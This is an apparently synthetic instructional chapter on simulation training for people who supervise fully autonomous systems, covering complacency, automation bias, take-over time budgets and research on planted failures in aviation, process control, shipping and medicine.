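# Simulation Training for People Who Supervise Fully Autonomous Systems

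## Why people lose the ability to step in

Simulation training puts the supervisors of an automated system through artificial failures so that they can still act when the real system fails. The need is greatest with fully autonomous systems, which normally carry out a whole task without human action, so people act only when something goes wrong. The supervisor is the person responsible for watching the system and stepping in, called an operator, a pilot or a remote operator in older trades. An intervention is any human act that stops, corrects, overrides or takes over from the system. Most of the evidence on late or mistaken interventions comes from aviation, process control and shipping, where machines took over routine control long ago.

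In a hypothetical chemical plant, software has run a distillation column (a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling it) without a fault from March to October. The operator used to run the column by hand, but she has not moved any of its valves since spring. Shortly after midnight one night, the gauge that measures the liquid at the foot of the column sticks at a normal reading. Feed keeps coming in, too little flows out, and the liquid rises. For a while, the software masks the first symptoms by making small adjustments to the heat. Two hours later the pressure passes a limit, the software switches itself off, and an alarm alerts the operator that she must take over.

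An operator who takes over a process column from the software has to remember how it behaves under manual control, including which valve to move first, how far to move it, and how long to wait for a response. She also has to know how full and hot the column is and what the software has done recently. Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity is the loss of both this skill and this current knowledge in people who no longer do the task themselves. The skill fades over weeks or months without practice. The knowledge can be lost in minutes, even by someone who ran the column by hand yesterday. A simulator session can restore the skill, but it can't provide knowledge of the column's state weeks later and can at most train operators to keep track of it.

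### What happens within minutes

Researchers define "out of the loop" differently. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, trace the phrase to a 1972 aircraft-control patent and find that some writers on driving mean a driver whose hands are off the wheel, while others mean a driver who has stopped monitoring the road. Teaching slides on a NASA site describe out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity as a failure to notice that something is wrong and a failure to understand what it is, which covers the operator's missing knowledge but not the decay of manual skill. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, count that decay among the consequences of being out of the loop.

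They also describe a Boeing 747 that slowly lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot did not notice. Once the autopilot no longer held the aircraft, it stalled and fell thousands of feet, and the crew recovered it only just above the ocean. This could have happened even to a pilot who had not forgotten how to fly, because the autopilot hid the symptoms, much as the software did at the column.

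Endsley and Kiris reported the classic experiment on this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a decision, and varied how much of the deciding was left to the students doing the task. Then the expert system failed and the students had to decide alone. Endsley and Kiris also measured situation awareness, which is the ability to perceive what is happening, understand it, and project what comes next. Lower awareness went with slower decisions after the failure, and how much control the students had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from active to passive processing, since people retain less of a situation when they watch a decision being made than when they have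 to make it themselves.

Endsley and Kiris's result is good evidence for the fast loss but no evidence for the slow one, since students in a laboratory have no years-old skill to forget. They showed that people out of the loop took longer to decide, not that they were unable to decide.

Professionals show something similar. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews a study in which air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft. In another study, pilots flew a simulated approach to landing and answered questions about what they were thinking. At higher levels of automation, when the pilots didn't have to interact with the system, their thoughts drifted more often to unrelated matters. They could have used their spare attention to plan the rest of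 the flight, but mostly they didn't.

### How checking breaks down

The operator at the column had two hours to catch the fault. One meter measures the flow into the column and another measures the flow out, and neither depends on the stuck gauge. Anyone who compared them every half hour would have noticed that liquid was building up.

Suppose she compares them once a shift. A column that can overfill in two hours needs more than one check a night, so she is being complacent. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant. Checking rarely is not always complacent, because a system that seldom fails and does little harm when it does needs few checks.

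Gouraud and colleagues credit the first experimental evidence of complacency to Parasuraman and others, who had non-pilots do a flight simulation that involved steering, managing fuel and watching the engines for faults. Participants who watched the engines themselves caught over 70 percent of the faults. When automation watched the engines and participants did the other two jobs by hand, they caught substantially fewer of the faults the automation missed. The drop disappeared when checking the automation was their only job. Complacency therefore seems to be at least partly a result of how people divide limited attention, and an exercise in which the trainee only waits for a fault will probably overstate her ability to catch one.

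Automation bias is a different lapse, in which people use the system's output as a substitute for their own search and judgement. For example, the software prints "column normal" on a status line, and the operator copies this into her log as her own finding without opening the page of readings behind it.

This leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the system did not report it. For example, no alarm sounds for the rising liquid, so the operator misses it, although the two flow meters in front of her disagree. Kaber and Endsley describe a fatal case, the crash of an MD-80 at Detroit in 1987. The crew had not set the wing flaps for take-off and relied on a warning system to alert them, but it was not working. A commission error is following the system's advice although it is wrong. For example, the diagnostic panel recommends more heat at two o'clock,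 and the operator turns up the heat, although both meters in front of her show that the column is far too full.

A critical stance is the opposite of all this. It means habitually checking what the system does or reports against independent evidence, and being ready to disagree with it. An operator with a critical stance reads the two meters, works out that more has gone in than has come out, and stops the feed while the status line still shows "column normal".

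Only operators' behaviour can show whether they have become complacent or kept a critical stance towards the software. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, warns against measuring this by asking them how far they trust it, because trust is an attitude, dependence is a behaviour, and the correlation between the two is positive but often low. People rely on automation they distrust when they are overloaded or when the company tells them to, and they ignore automation they trust when they enjoy doing the task themselves. An operator who calls herself sceptical but reads the meters only once a shift is still complacent.

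### What full autonomy changes

Much of this research concerns people who still do part of the work, such as pilots who use an autopilot but may still fly some landings by hand. Under full autonomy, the job no longer provides any practice, so the person who must take over is the one least used to doing so. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony in 1983.

The employer has to arrange the practice instead. If the plant sends the operator to a simulator every spring, each visit after the first is a refresher session, which is repeat practice meant to restore or keep a skill she learned earlier. The retention interval is the time between her last practice of a skill and when she needs it or is tested on it. On the October night, it is about seven months. Fidelity is how closely the simulator matches the real column in behaviour, controls and timing. Transfer occurs when a skill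 she practised carries over to a failure she did not practise, or from the simulator to the real column. The plant could also use planted faults during her shifts. A planted fault is an artificial fault or threat that somebody puts into live work without warning, to train or test the people watching.

Failures also become so rare that an operator may never see one. A first failure is the first time a person sees a failure in a system that has so far worked. Wickens calls this a "black swan", a very rare event that the user does not expect to happen, at least not to her. In his example, failures occur 0.1 percent of the time across all users, but the typical user never experiences one. Gouraud and colleagues write that operators tend to underestimate the chance of error in systems that fail once in ten million hours of use. The operator at the column had good reason to expect the software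 to work, because it had worked on every shift since March until the one on which it failed.

Software can also adjust a column's valves every few seconds all night, too often for anyone to approve each change. At best, a person can sample the decisions afterwards or watch the results. Kaber and Endsley list observing a controller's actions and accepting or rejecting them among the roles in which people often perform poorly when they have to step in. When decisions come faster than anyone can review them, a supervisor who formally has that role mostly can't perform it.

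Kaber and Endsley would rather change the machine than the person, by giving people back some of the control. Wickens likewise recommends a lower degree of automation in safety-critical systems. An organisation that has chosen full autonomy has ruled that out, but it can still use two other remedies Wickens lists. One is to show people what the automation is doing and why, which made automation failures less damaging in 12 of the 15 studies he counts. The other is training, including exposure to a simulated failure before a real one. Training and better displays compete for the same money, so a plant that buys simulator hours while its status line still reads "column normal" may be spending that money in the wrong place.

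### Does more automation make the take-over worse?

If full autonomy erodes people's ability to step in, partial automation should erode it too, and more automation should erode it further. The more of a task a machine does, the better the results while it works and the worse they are once it fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

The main evidence for this is a 2014 meta-analysis by a group led by Onnasch, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more within one stage of a task, or when it moves to a later stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Few of the experiments reported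 effect sizes, so the group ranked the conditions within each experiment, counting two conditions as different only if the difference was statistically significant. It then correlated the ranks. A correlation of +1 means that the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

| Measure | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Results while the automation works | +0.51 |
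| Results when people must take over after a breakdown | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload as people report it | −0.24 |

The take-over figure is based on nine experiments, five of which had results in the expected direction. Because the method uses ranks, it shows the direction of the effect but not how many seconds or errors a step up in automation adds.

The group's most striking figure comes from six experiments in which the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action, where the take-over correlation fell to −0.90. A threshold at that point would matter a great deal for fully autonomous systems, which are far beyond it. But judging by the values tabulated for each experiment, only two of the six measured a take-over, so the figure is a good reason to suspect a threshold but a weak basis for asserting one.

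Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic process-control simulators, object to the whole approach. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they note that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Their table of those four lists only one take-over result, a null result from en route air traffic controllers. They conclude that the pooled result may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours, but that there is little evidence for it in complex work. Their complaint about missing data is fair, but one null result from one group of controllers is weak evidence for the opposite view.

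In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack model's prediction with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole plant. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. During the procedures, a valve failed to close. More automation did not make the crews significantly worse at dealing with the valve, and their measured situation awareness went up. They concluded that the model has little to offer designers of complex systems.

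Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most serious is that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working and helping the crew. It is no surprise if a system that still works does no harm. The operator at the column faces a failure of the automation itself, so this objection alone removes most of the study's value as evidence about fully autonomous systems.

The second objection is that the awareness questionnaire asked operators which plant readings were important, not what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the study, with eight crews in each condition, may have been too small to detect a real difference, and that it did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off. Finally, they argue that Jamieson and Skraaning gave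 too little weight to the operators' own ratings of being out of the loop, which did follow the lumberjack pattern. That is a fair point, but these ratings are opinions, and the crews' handling of the valve showed no decline.

In a later commentary, Endsley also called the nuclear claim unsupported, citing flaws in method and concept. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that their measure of situation awareness can't be dismissed for insufficient validation, because no such measure has been validated enough in process control. They may be right, but without a validated measure, their finding that awareness improved is hard to rely on.

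In laboratory tasks, people tend to cope worse with a breakdown when the automation had been doing more of the work. It is still unclear whether trained professionals suffer the same loss, and how large it is, as Wickens and colleagues acknowledge.

Neither camp has tested anything like the October night. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, which was typical in scale, thirty university students worked through ten-minute trials, each with three "failures" that meant one minute of manual control. Sessions that short can reveal a loss of awareness but not seven months of fading skill, so the dispute doesn't cover the slow half of out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity. None of the 18 pooled experiments let people rehearse a failure beforehand, so the average penalty of −0.34 was measured in people without that training. Anyone designing exercises for a real control room will have to measure the loss in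 its own operators.

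## Deciding what people must be able to do

Before a plant can measure what its operators have lost, someone has to list what they need to be able to do. The designer starts with the possible failures and asks, for each one, how long the process can run before serious damage and what a person could usefully do in that time. The stuck gauge on the column left two hours to act. A burst pipe might leave two seconds, which is too little time for an operator to respond, even with training.

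### Sorting failures by the time they leave

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives rules for this sorting. She recommends automatic shutdown where stopping the process is simple and cheap. A person can't help when a failure does its damage within a few seconds and without warning, so the process then needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that isn't possible and the harm would be unacceptable, she advises against building the process.

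People handle the slower failures. An operator can shut a process down by hand if it can tolerate a delay of several minutes while she works out what is happening. But some processes, such as an aircraft's flight, can't just be stopped. A person or an automatic system then has to keep the process stable, which takes far more skill than pressing a stop button.

For failures that leave less time than this but more than a few seconds, Bainbridge suggests that operators "buy time" with overlearned responses, which they have practised well past the point of getting them right and can carry out before they understand the fault. Operators need frequent practice on a high-fidelity simulator, and designers need to understand the failures well enough to be sure they have covered every category. If a response takes more actions than a person can complete in time, the automation has to do some of them.

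The designer can therefore put each failure in one of three groups: automatic shutdown, a stop by a person, or a take-over, in which the person runs the process by hand. For most of the October night, the operator only needed to be able to stop the process. To shut off the feed at one o'clock, she had to see that more liquid was going in than coming out, but she didn't have to remember how the column responds to a change in heat. Once the software had switched itself off, she had to take over, which required both. Each time the designer can safely move a failure from take-over to stop, or from stop to automatic shutdown, people have one less demanding skill to learn.

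The available time also depends on how people find out about the failure. An operator who compares the flow meters every half hour has about an hour and a half left when she notices the rising liquid. If she waits for the alarm, she may have only minutes. The designer should record both times, because an exercise that always starts with an alarm trains people only for the shorter one.

### How long a person needs

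The time available has to be longer than the time a person needs to understand the situation and act. Some figures for this come from merchant ships. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, surveyed 47 master mariners, who are qualified to command a ship, about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. A captain resting in a cabin has no part in running the ship until the call comes, so the survey is a rough stand-in for an autonomous ship with a small crew who don't watch it constantly but come when alerted.

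The captains said that in their most recent emergency they took 3.2 minutes on average to reach the bridge, understand the situation and take control, and had 10.3 minutes available. In their most stressful emergency, they took 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. But some captains generally need longer. Nine of the 47 said they need five minutes, in which a ship at 18 knots covers one and a half nautical miles. The slowest said ten minutes, which is longer than the average time available in the most stressful emergency. To know how often people arrive too late, a designer has to compare the time needed with the time available for each call.

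Experience did not seem to help, as the captains' years at sea had almost no correlation with the time they said they needed. The quality of the handover may matter more. Of 37 captains who described their most stressful call, 27 rated the junior officer's briefing as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. An autonomous ship has no junior officer to explain what has happened, so its supervisor would have to learn this from alarms and displays alone.

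These are recollections from a small sample, as Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge, and they include the walk to the bridge, which a remote operator doesn't have to make. Other figures differ widely. Wróbel and colleagues cite studies that put a safe take-over at around 20 seconds or more for someone already at the controls. Bainbridge reports that operators in manually run plants may come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A plant or a shipping company therefore has to time its own people, starting from whatever they are really doing when they are called, rather than use a figure from another industry.

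### The parts of an intervention

A single take-over time also does not show which part of the intervention went wrong. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues reconstruct the crash of a Watchkeeper, a surveillance drone that lands itself while a crew watches from a ground station. The drone touched down in a crosswind at West Wales Airport in June 2018, but its landing software did not register the contact. As designed, the software abandoned the landing, and the drone began to climb for another attempt. The crew missed the alert because it was hard to see. They saw grass under the drone on a video feed and believed it had landed there.

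The crew also knew from earlier trials that they had to cut the engine quickly if the drone came down on grass. The software abandoned the landing, and four seconds later the pilot gave the command to abandon it by hand. Two seconds after that, the pilot cut the engine, and the drone fell from 40 feet and glided across a road into a tree.

The pilot carried out the engine cut quickly and correctly, so more practice at it would not have saved the drone. The crew failed to notice the alert and misjudged what the drone was doing. Under Bainbridge's rules, the automation should handle a failure that leaves six seconds to respond, and it was already doing so. The list of failures therefore also needs to include situations in which the supervisor should not intervene.

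It helps to break an intervention into five parts: noticing, diagnosing, deciding, acting and handing back. Each needs its own kind of practice.

Supervisors must be able to notice when something is wrong, but Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens on the screen. Alarms should therefore do the continuous monitoring. Making people keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. They can instead practise a short routine of comparing independent readings, including in exercises where an alarm fails to sound.

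**Diagnosing.** The supervisor has to work out what has failed and what the automation is doing about it. Bainbridge considers simple pictures adequate for practising on faults that show in the steady appearance of a control panel. People who have to recognise a fault from changes over time, as with the rising liquid, need a simulation that shows those changes.

Supervisors must be able to decide whether to leave the system alone, stop it or take over, usually on incomplete information. An exercise should set a realistic deadline and count a correct decision that comes too late as a failure.

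**Acting.** An experienced process operator brings a process smoothly to a new target level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. According to Bainbridge, lack of practice mainly damages operators' judgement of how large an adjustment to make and when. It also makes diagnosis harder, because they can't easily tell a fault in the process from the effect of their own clumsy corrections. Operators should practise on a process that is already disturbed, because it will be disturbed when they take over.

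When handing control back to the software, somebody has to check that the fault is gone, that the software has the right targets, and that it has actually taken over. Bainbridge mentions examples of people making mistakes when setting up automatic equipment that gives too little feedback. An exercise that ends as soon as the trainee has rescued the process gives no practice in these checks.

### Which skills fade

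How much training time each skill deserves depends on how well people retain it without practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. A second pilot, working for the experimenters, did tasks on request but volunteered no help.

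The pilots could still fly by hand. On the arrival, without the autopilot or the display that shows how to steer, they left their assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They missed the assigned speed by more than 10 knots seven times, compared with four times on autopilot, and the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet five times, compared with once on autopilot. None of these differences was statistically significant. They did worse in the hectic minutes after abandoning a landing, when they missed 12 of 32 speeds while hand-flying with the steering display but only two without it.

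Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to use radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. All but one could still tune a beacon. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot made no errors. The pilots knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

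Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then introduced three faults. The altimeter and the heading indicator failed on the pilot's side only, so correct readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit. The third fault made every airspeed reading wrong.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Result |
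|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| Airspeed | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, though people in an experiment probably expect trouble. They responded less well, and identifying the fault did not guarantee the right action in time. All five pilots who didn't check another altimeter left their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who did. With the false airspeed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

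Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for the pilots, so they could not measure how much each had lost. The pilots had also practised some skills more than others. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none practised navigating by beacons alone. The gap might therefore reflect how often the pilots had used each skill rather than how easily people forget it.

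Casner and colleagues describe an experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested them after four months without any flying. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and handle the controls held up surprisingly well, but their memory for procedures, tracking of completed steps and recognition of abnormal situations had declined significantly. Unequal practice can't explain this difference, because all of these skills had gone unused for the same four months.

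Medicine has produced newer evidence on noticing. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. After that, doctors performed colonoscopies with or without AI depending on the date. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

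The fall of six percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal variation, changes in the mix of patients or a trend over time could also explain it. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

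*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while using it, and after its removal. They found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of five millimetres or more in 29.7 percent of examinations before AI and 30.0 percent after its removal. Among the six experienced doctors, the share fell from 28.3 to 27.2 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. With so few doctors, the result is also compatible with a fall to roughly 23 percent, so it doesn't rule out a loss like the Polish one.

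Pedersen and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may last only while people keep using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had fallen into the habit of searching less, rather than forgotten what a polyp looks like. A supervisor of a fully autonomous system never stops using it, so she is more like the Polish doctors. She may need practice in searching without a prompt more than lessons in recognising faults.

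### Dividing the training time

Together, these results support spending most simulator time on diagnosing, keeping track of the process and deciding, and less on handling the controls. None of the studies gives a ratio. If the operator at the column has four hours in the simulator each spring, one hour on the valves and three on diagnosis and decisions would be a sensible start. The plant can then shift time towards whichever part of the intervention she fails.

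This division suits only people who once mastered the controls. Casner and colleagues attach that condition to their advice, and Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator hired after the software took over may never have run a column by hand. She needs a full course in manual control before anyone can decide how little practice will maintain the skill.

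More hours on diagnosis may also achieve little if the exercises are poor. Seven of the pilots in Casner and colleagues' study said their airline at least sometimes gave them practice with puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse a few familiar failures. The group was small and the pilots reported their own amount of practice, so the result suggests that such training can be ineffective but doesn't establish it.

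Casner and colleagues also found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). They suggest pilots might keep their navigation skills by following the automation's work more actively, but doubt that people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails. Active monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for practice.

### Faults nobody can simulate

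The list of failures will be incomplete, however well the designer divides the time. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Engineers may also predict a fault that has never happened without knowing how the system would behave during it. She concludes that training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Trainers can still use faults that are known to them but not to the trainees, to give trainees practice in solving a problem with the information they have.

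One such strategy at the column is to compare inflow with outflow, which reveals a stuck gauge as well as leaks and blocked outlets that no trainer thought of. Another is to gain time before looking for the cause, for example by cutting the feed. People have to practise such strategies on actual problems. Bainbridge argues that operators who learn about a process only in a classroom will understand little of it and soon forget it.

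Written procedures don't remove the need for this, because they can't cover every possibility and plants rely on operators to fill the gaps. Bainbridge finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

Her advice to teach general strategies is compatible with her advice to overlearn fixed responses, because the two suit different amounts of time. Operators who have 30 seconds need a response they can carry out without having to think it through. With half an hour, they can investigate, and a fixed response may do harm if the fault only resembles the one they practised. The Watchkeeper crash illustrates this risk, since cutting the engine was the right response to a situation that the crew was not in. Training that drills a fast response should therefore also drill a quick check that it applies.

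### Whether training is the right remedy

Some safety researchers distrust training as a remedy. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long used training to make people fit the technology. They compare this with Procrustes, the robber in Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit them to his bed. Training makes people "shorter" when it confines them to prescribed actions and "longer" when it stretches their abilities to meet the machine's demands.

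They mainly object to treating variation in how people work as a defect. Designers can't foresee all the conditions in which people will use a system, so it keeps running only because people adapt. Training that suppresses this variation removes the ability to adapt that the system depends on.

The best reply to Hollnagel and Dekker's objection is their own example of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing insisted that pilots moving from earlier models needed no extra training, although the new model had software that could push the nose down, which pilots had not been told about. Two fatal crashes followed. Hollnagel and Dekker write that this denied pilots the chance to stretch their capabilities to meet the surprise. Their objection is therefore strong against drilling people to comply, which Bainbridge also criticised, but weak against training that widens what people can do. If a supervisor's job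 gives her no practice, leaving her unconstrained won't be enough for her to adapt to a failure.

Part of the objection still holds. Hiding the software from the pilots was a failure of design and disclosure, and training would only have compensated for it. The same applies to the barely visible alert in the Watchkeeper's ground station. Lynch and colleagues recommend further training for unexpected situations, but they also suggest a more prominent alert, an added sound, and possibly switching off the video during landing. A more noticeable alert would help crews even when their trained habit of looking at the right screen lapses.

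Before adding an exercise for a failure, the designer should check whether a better display or an automatic stop would remove the need for it. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking the people who do the work what obstacles the organisation puts in their way. Their answers may show that the training list includes skills nobody should need.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A supervisor in a control room watches six driverless delivery vans in a town. She can stop any of them with one command and drive one slowly by remote control.

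| Failure or event | Time available | Response | Skill needed | Exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A child runs in front of a van | 1 second | Automatic braking | Handing back: checking the scene before the van moves again | Release vans after emergency stops, some of which are not yet safe to release |
| A van brakes hard for something the camera does not show | 5 seconds | Leave it alone | Reading the van's status before overriding it | Mix justified stops with faulty ones, and count overriding a justified stop as an error |
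| A van mistakes floodwater for dry road | 28 seconds | Human stop | Overlearned stop command, sent to the right van | Short, frequent drills while another van needs attention |
| A van halts on a level crossing and its software will not move it | 3 minutes | Human take-over | Remote driving, and warning the railway | Drive the van clear, sometimes with a van that will not respond |
| A van's estimated position drifts away from its true one | 10 minutes | Human stop in a safe place | Comparing the camera view with the map | Faults with similar first symptoms, where the trainee must give evidence for her diagnosis |
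| Two vans call for help together | 1 minute for one, 8 for the other | Deal with the urgent one first | Deciding which van can wait | Pairs of calls in which the first to arrive is the less urgent |

The time for the flood comes from a short calculation. The van is 300 metres from the water and moves at 10 metres per second. It needs 20 metres to stop, so the stop command must reach it within 28 seconds. The supervisor's screen alerts her after 5 seconds. She takes 12 seconds to open the camera view and recognise the water, then 3 seconds to decide. The command takes 2 seconds to arrive. The total is 22 seconds, which leaves a margin of 6 seconds.

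If she is busy with another van and starts 10 seconds late, the total is 32 seconds and the van is in the water. Drills might save her a second or two, but they can't prevent another van from needing her attention at the same moment. The company would do better to limit the vans to half speed in heavy rain on roads that flood, which would give her almost a minute. It could also route the vans around the level crossing, so that nothing on the list would require her to drive a van by remote control.

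## Simulating failures so that people keep checking

The operator at the column can use her skill at diagnosis only if she notices that something is wrong. On the October night, after seven months of faultless running, she had little reason to compare the two flow meters. The plant could easily warn her that the software sometimes fails, but in a series of experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology, many people who had received such a warning still missed failures or followed wrong advice. People who had also seen the automation fail checked it more, but mainly for the kind of failure they had seen.

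### The simulated spacecraft

The experiments used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes five subsystems that automatically keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions within their target ranges. Occasionally a valve leaks or blocks, or a sensor fails. An automated aid then sets off an alarm, displays a diagnosis and lists what to do. The participant keeps the faulty subsystem stable by hand and orders a repair, which takes 60 seconds and works only if the order matches the real fault.

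Participants can also find faults without the aid, from tank levels, gas flows and graphs of the last four minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds, so the computer logs every look. The researchers worked out beforehand which readings would confirm or refute each diagnosis. They could then measure a participant's critical stance by the share of those readings the participant had opened before accepting the diagnosis.

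Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared at random. Both tasks took attention away from the checking.

The task resembles supervising a fully autonomous system, since the life support runs by itself and people act only when something breaks. The participants were engineering students who had spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, so they knew how to check the aid. But a fault occurred every few minutes, so no participant had seven months without a fault in which to stop checking.

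### Wrong diagnoses, then missed faults

The Berlin group first tested training with wrong diagnoses in a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise. Some trainees saw the aid misdiagnose faults, while others were only told that it might fail. In the test that followed, trainees who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But while the aid was reporting no fault, they looked at the readings no more than the others did, because they still took the absence of an alarm as proof that all was well.

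Seeing failures did not fully protect people either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21 percent of all participants in a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey followed a wrong diagnosis from the decision aid. Participants who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without enough checking.

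Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite case, in which the aid failed to report a fault. They recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. Half then practised on ten faults that the aid reported and diagnosed correctly. The other half practised with an aid that failed to report two of the ten. To make sure these trainees noticed both failures, the experimenter had them record every fault they found and gave them feedback after each 20-minute unit.

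The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, failed to report the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| Behaviour in the test | Saw unreported faults in training | Only received a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault, during the first nine faults | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Missed the first unreported fault | 18.2% | 80% |
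| Missed the second unreported fault | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

The percentages for the first unreported fault are consistent with 2 of 11 people and 8 of 10. The groups are tiny, but chance would rarely produce so large a difference. The trained students had also checked the readings about a third more often while nothing seemed to be wrong, the habit that would have saved the column.

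The gap had almost closed by the second unreported fault. By then, the students who had only received a warning had met one unreported fault in the test itself, and that seems to have helped them as much as training had helped the others. This suggests that exercises may need to include very few failures. Trainees should still see their first failure in a simulator, because the first one they meet in a real plant may cause damage.

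None of this helped against the wrong diagnosis, which 74 percent of the participants followed. By then everyone had encountered at least two unreported faults, so the equal error rates can't show the effect of the training alone. The first nine faults provide cleaner evidence, because the aid had not yet failed in the test. During those faults, students opened an average of 60 percent of the readings relevant to each diagnosis, with no significant difference between the groups. There is no sign of a large benefit, though a small one could easily go undetected with 23 participants.

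Looking for unreported faults and checking diagnoses also seem to be separate habits. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis had previously opened 89 percent of the relevant readings, while those who followed it had opened 49 percent. The two groups did not differ in how often they looked at readings while the aid reported no fault. A trainer therefore can't assume that an operator who scans her screens diligently will also question the aid's diagnoses.

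### Each function has to fail in training

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include every automated function and the ways it can fail. This follows from the two experiments together, in which people who were given wrong diagnoses learned to check diagnoses, and people who experienced unreported faults learned to look for them.

People can reasonably keep these doubts apart, because an alarm that misses some faults may still be right whenever it sounds. Research on warning systems, which Bahner and colleagues cite, distinguishes reliance (taking no precautions while the alarm is silent) from compliance (acting when it sounds). Missed faults are a reason to rely less on silence, and false alarms are a reason to comply less readily. Researchers still dispute how independent the two are. Muir and Moray (1996) found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another,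 but they studied trust, and an operator might trust a system less without checking its other functions more closely.

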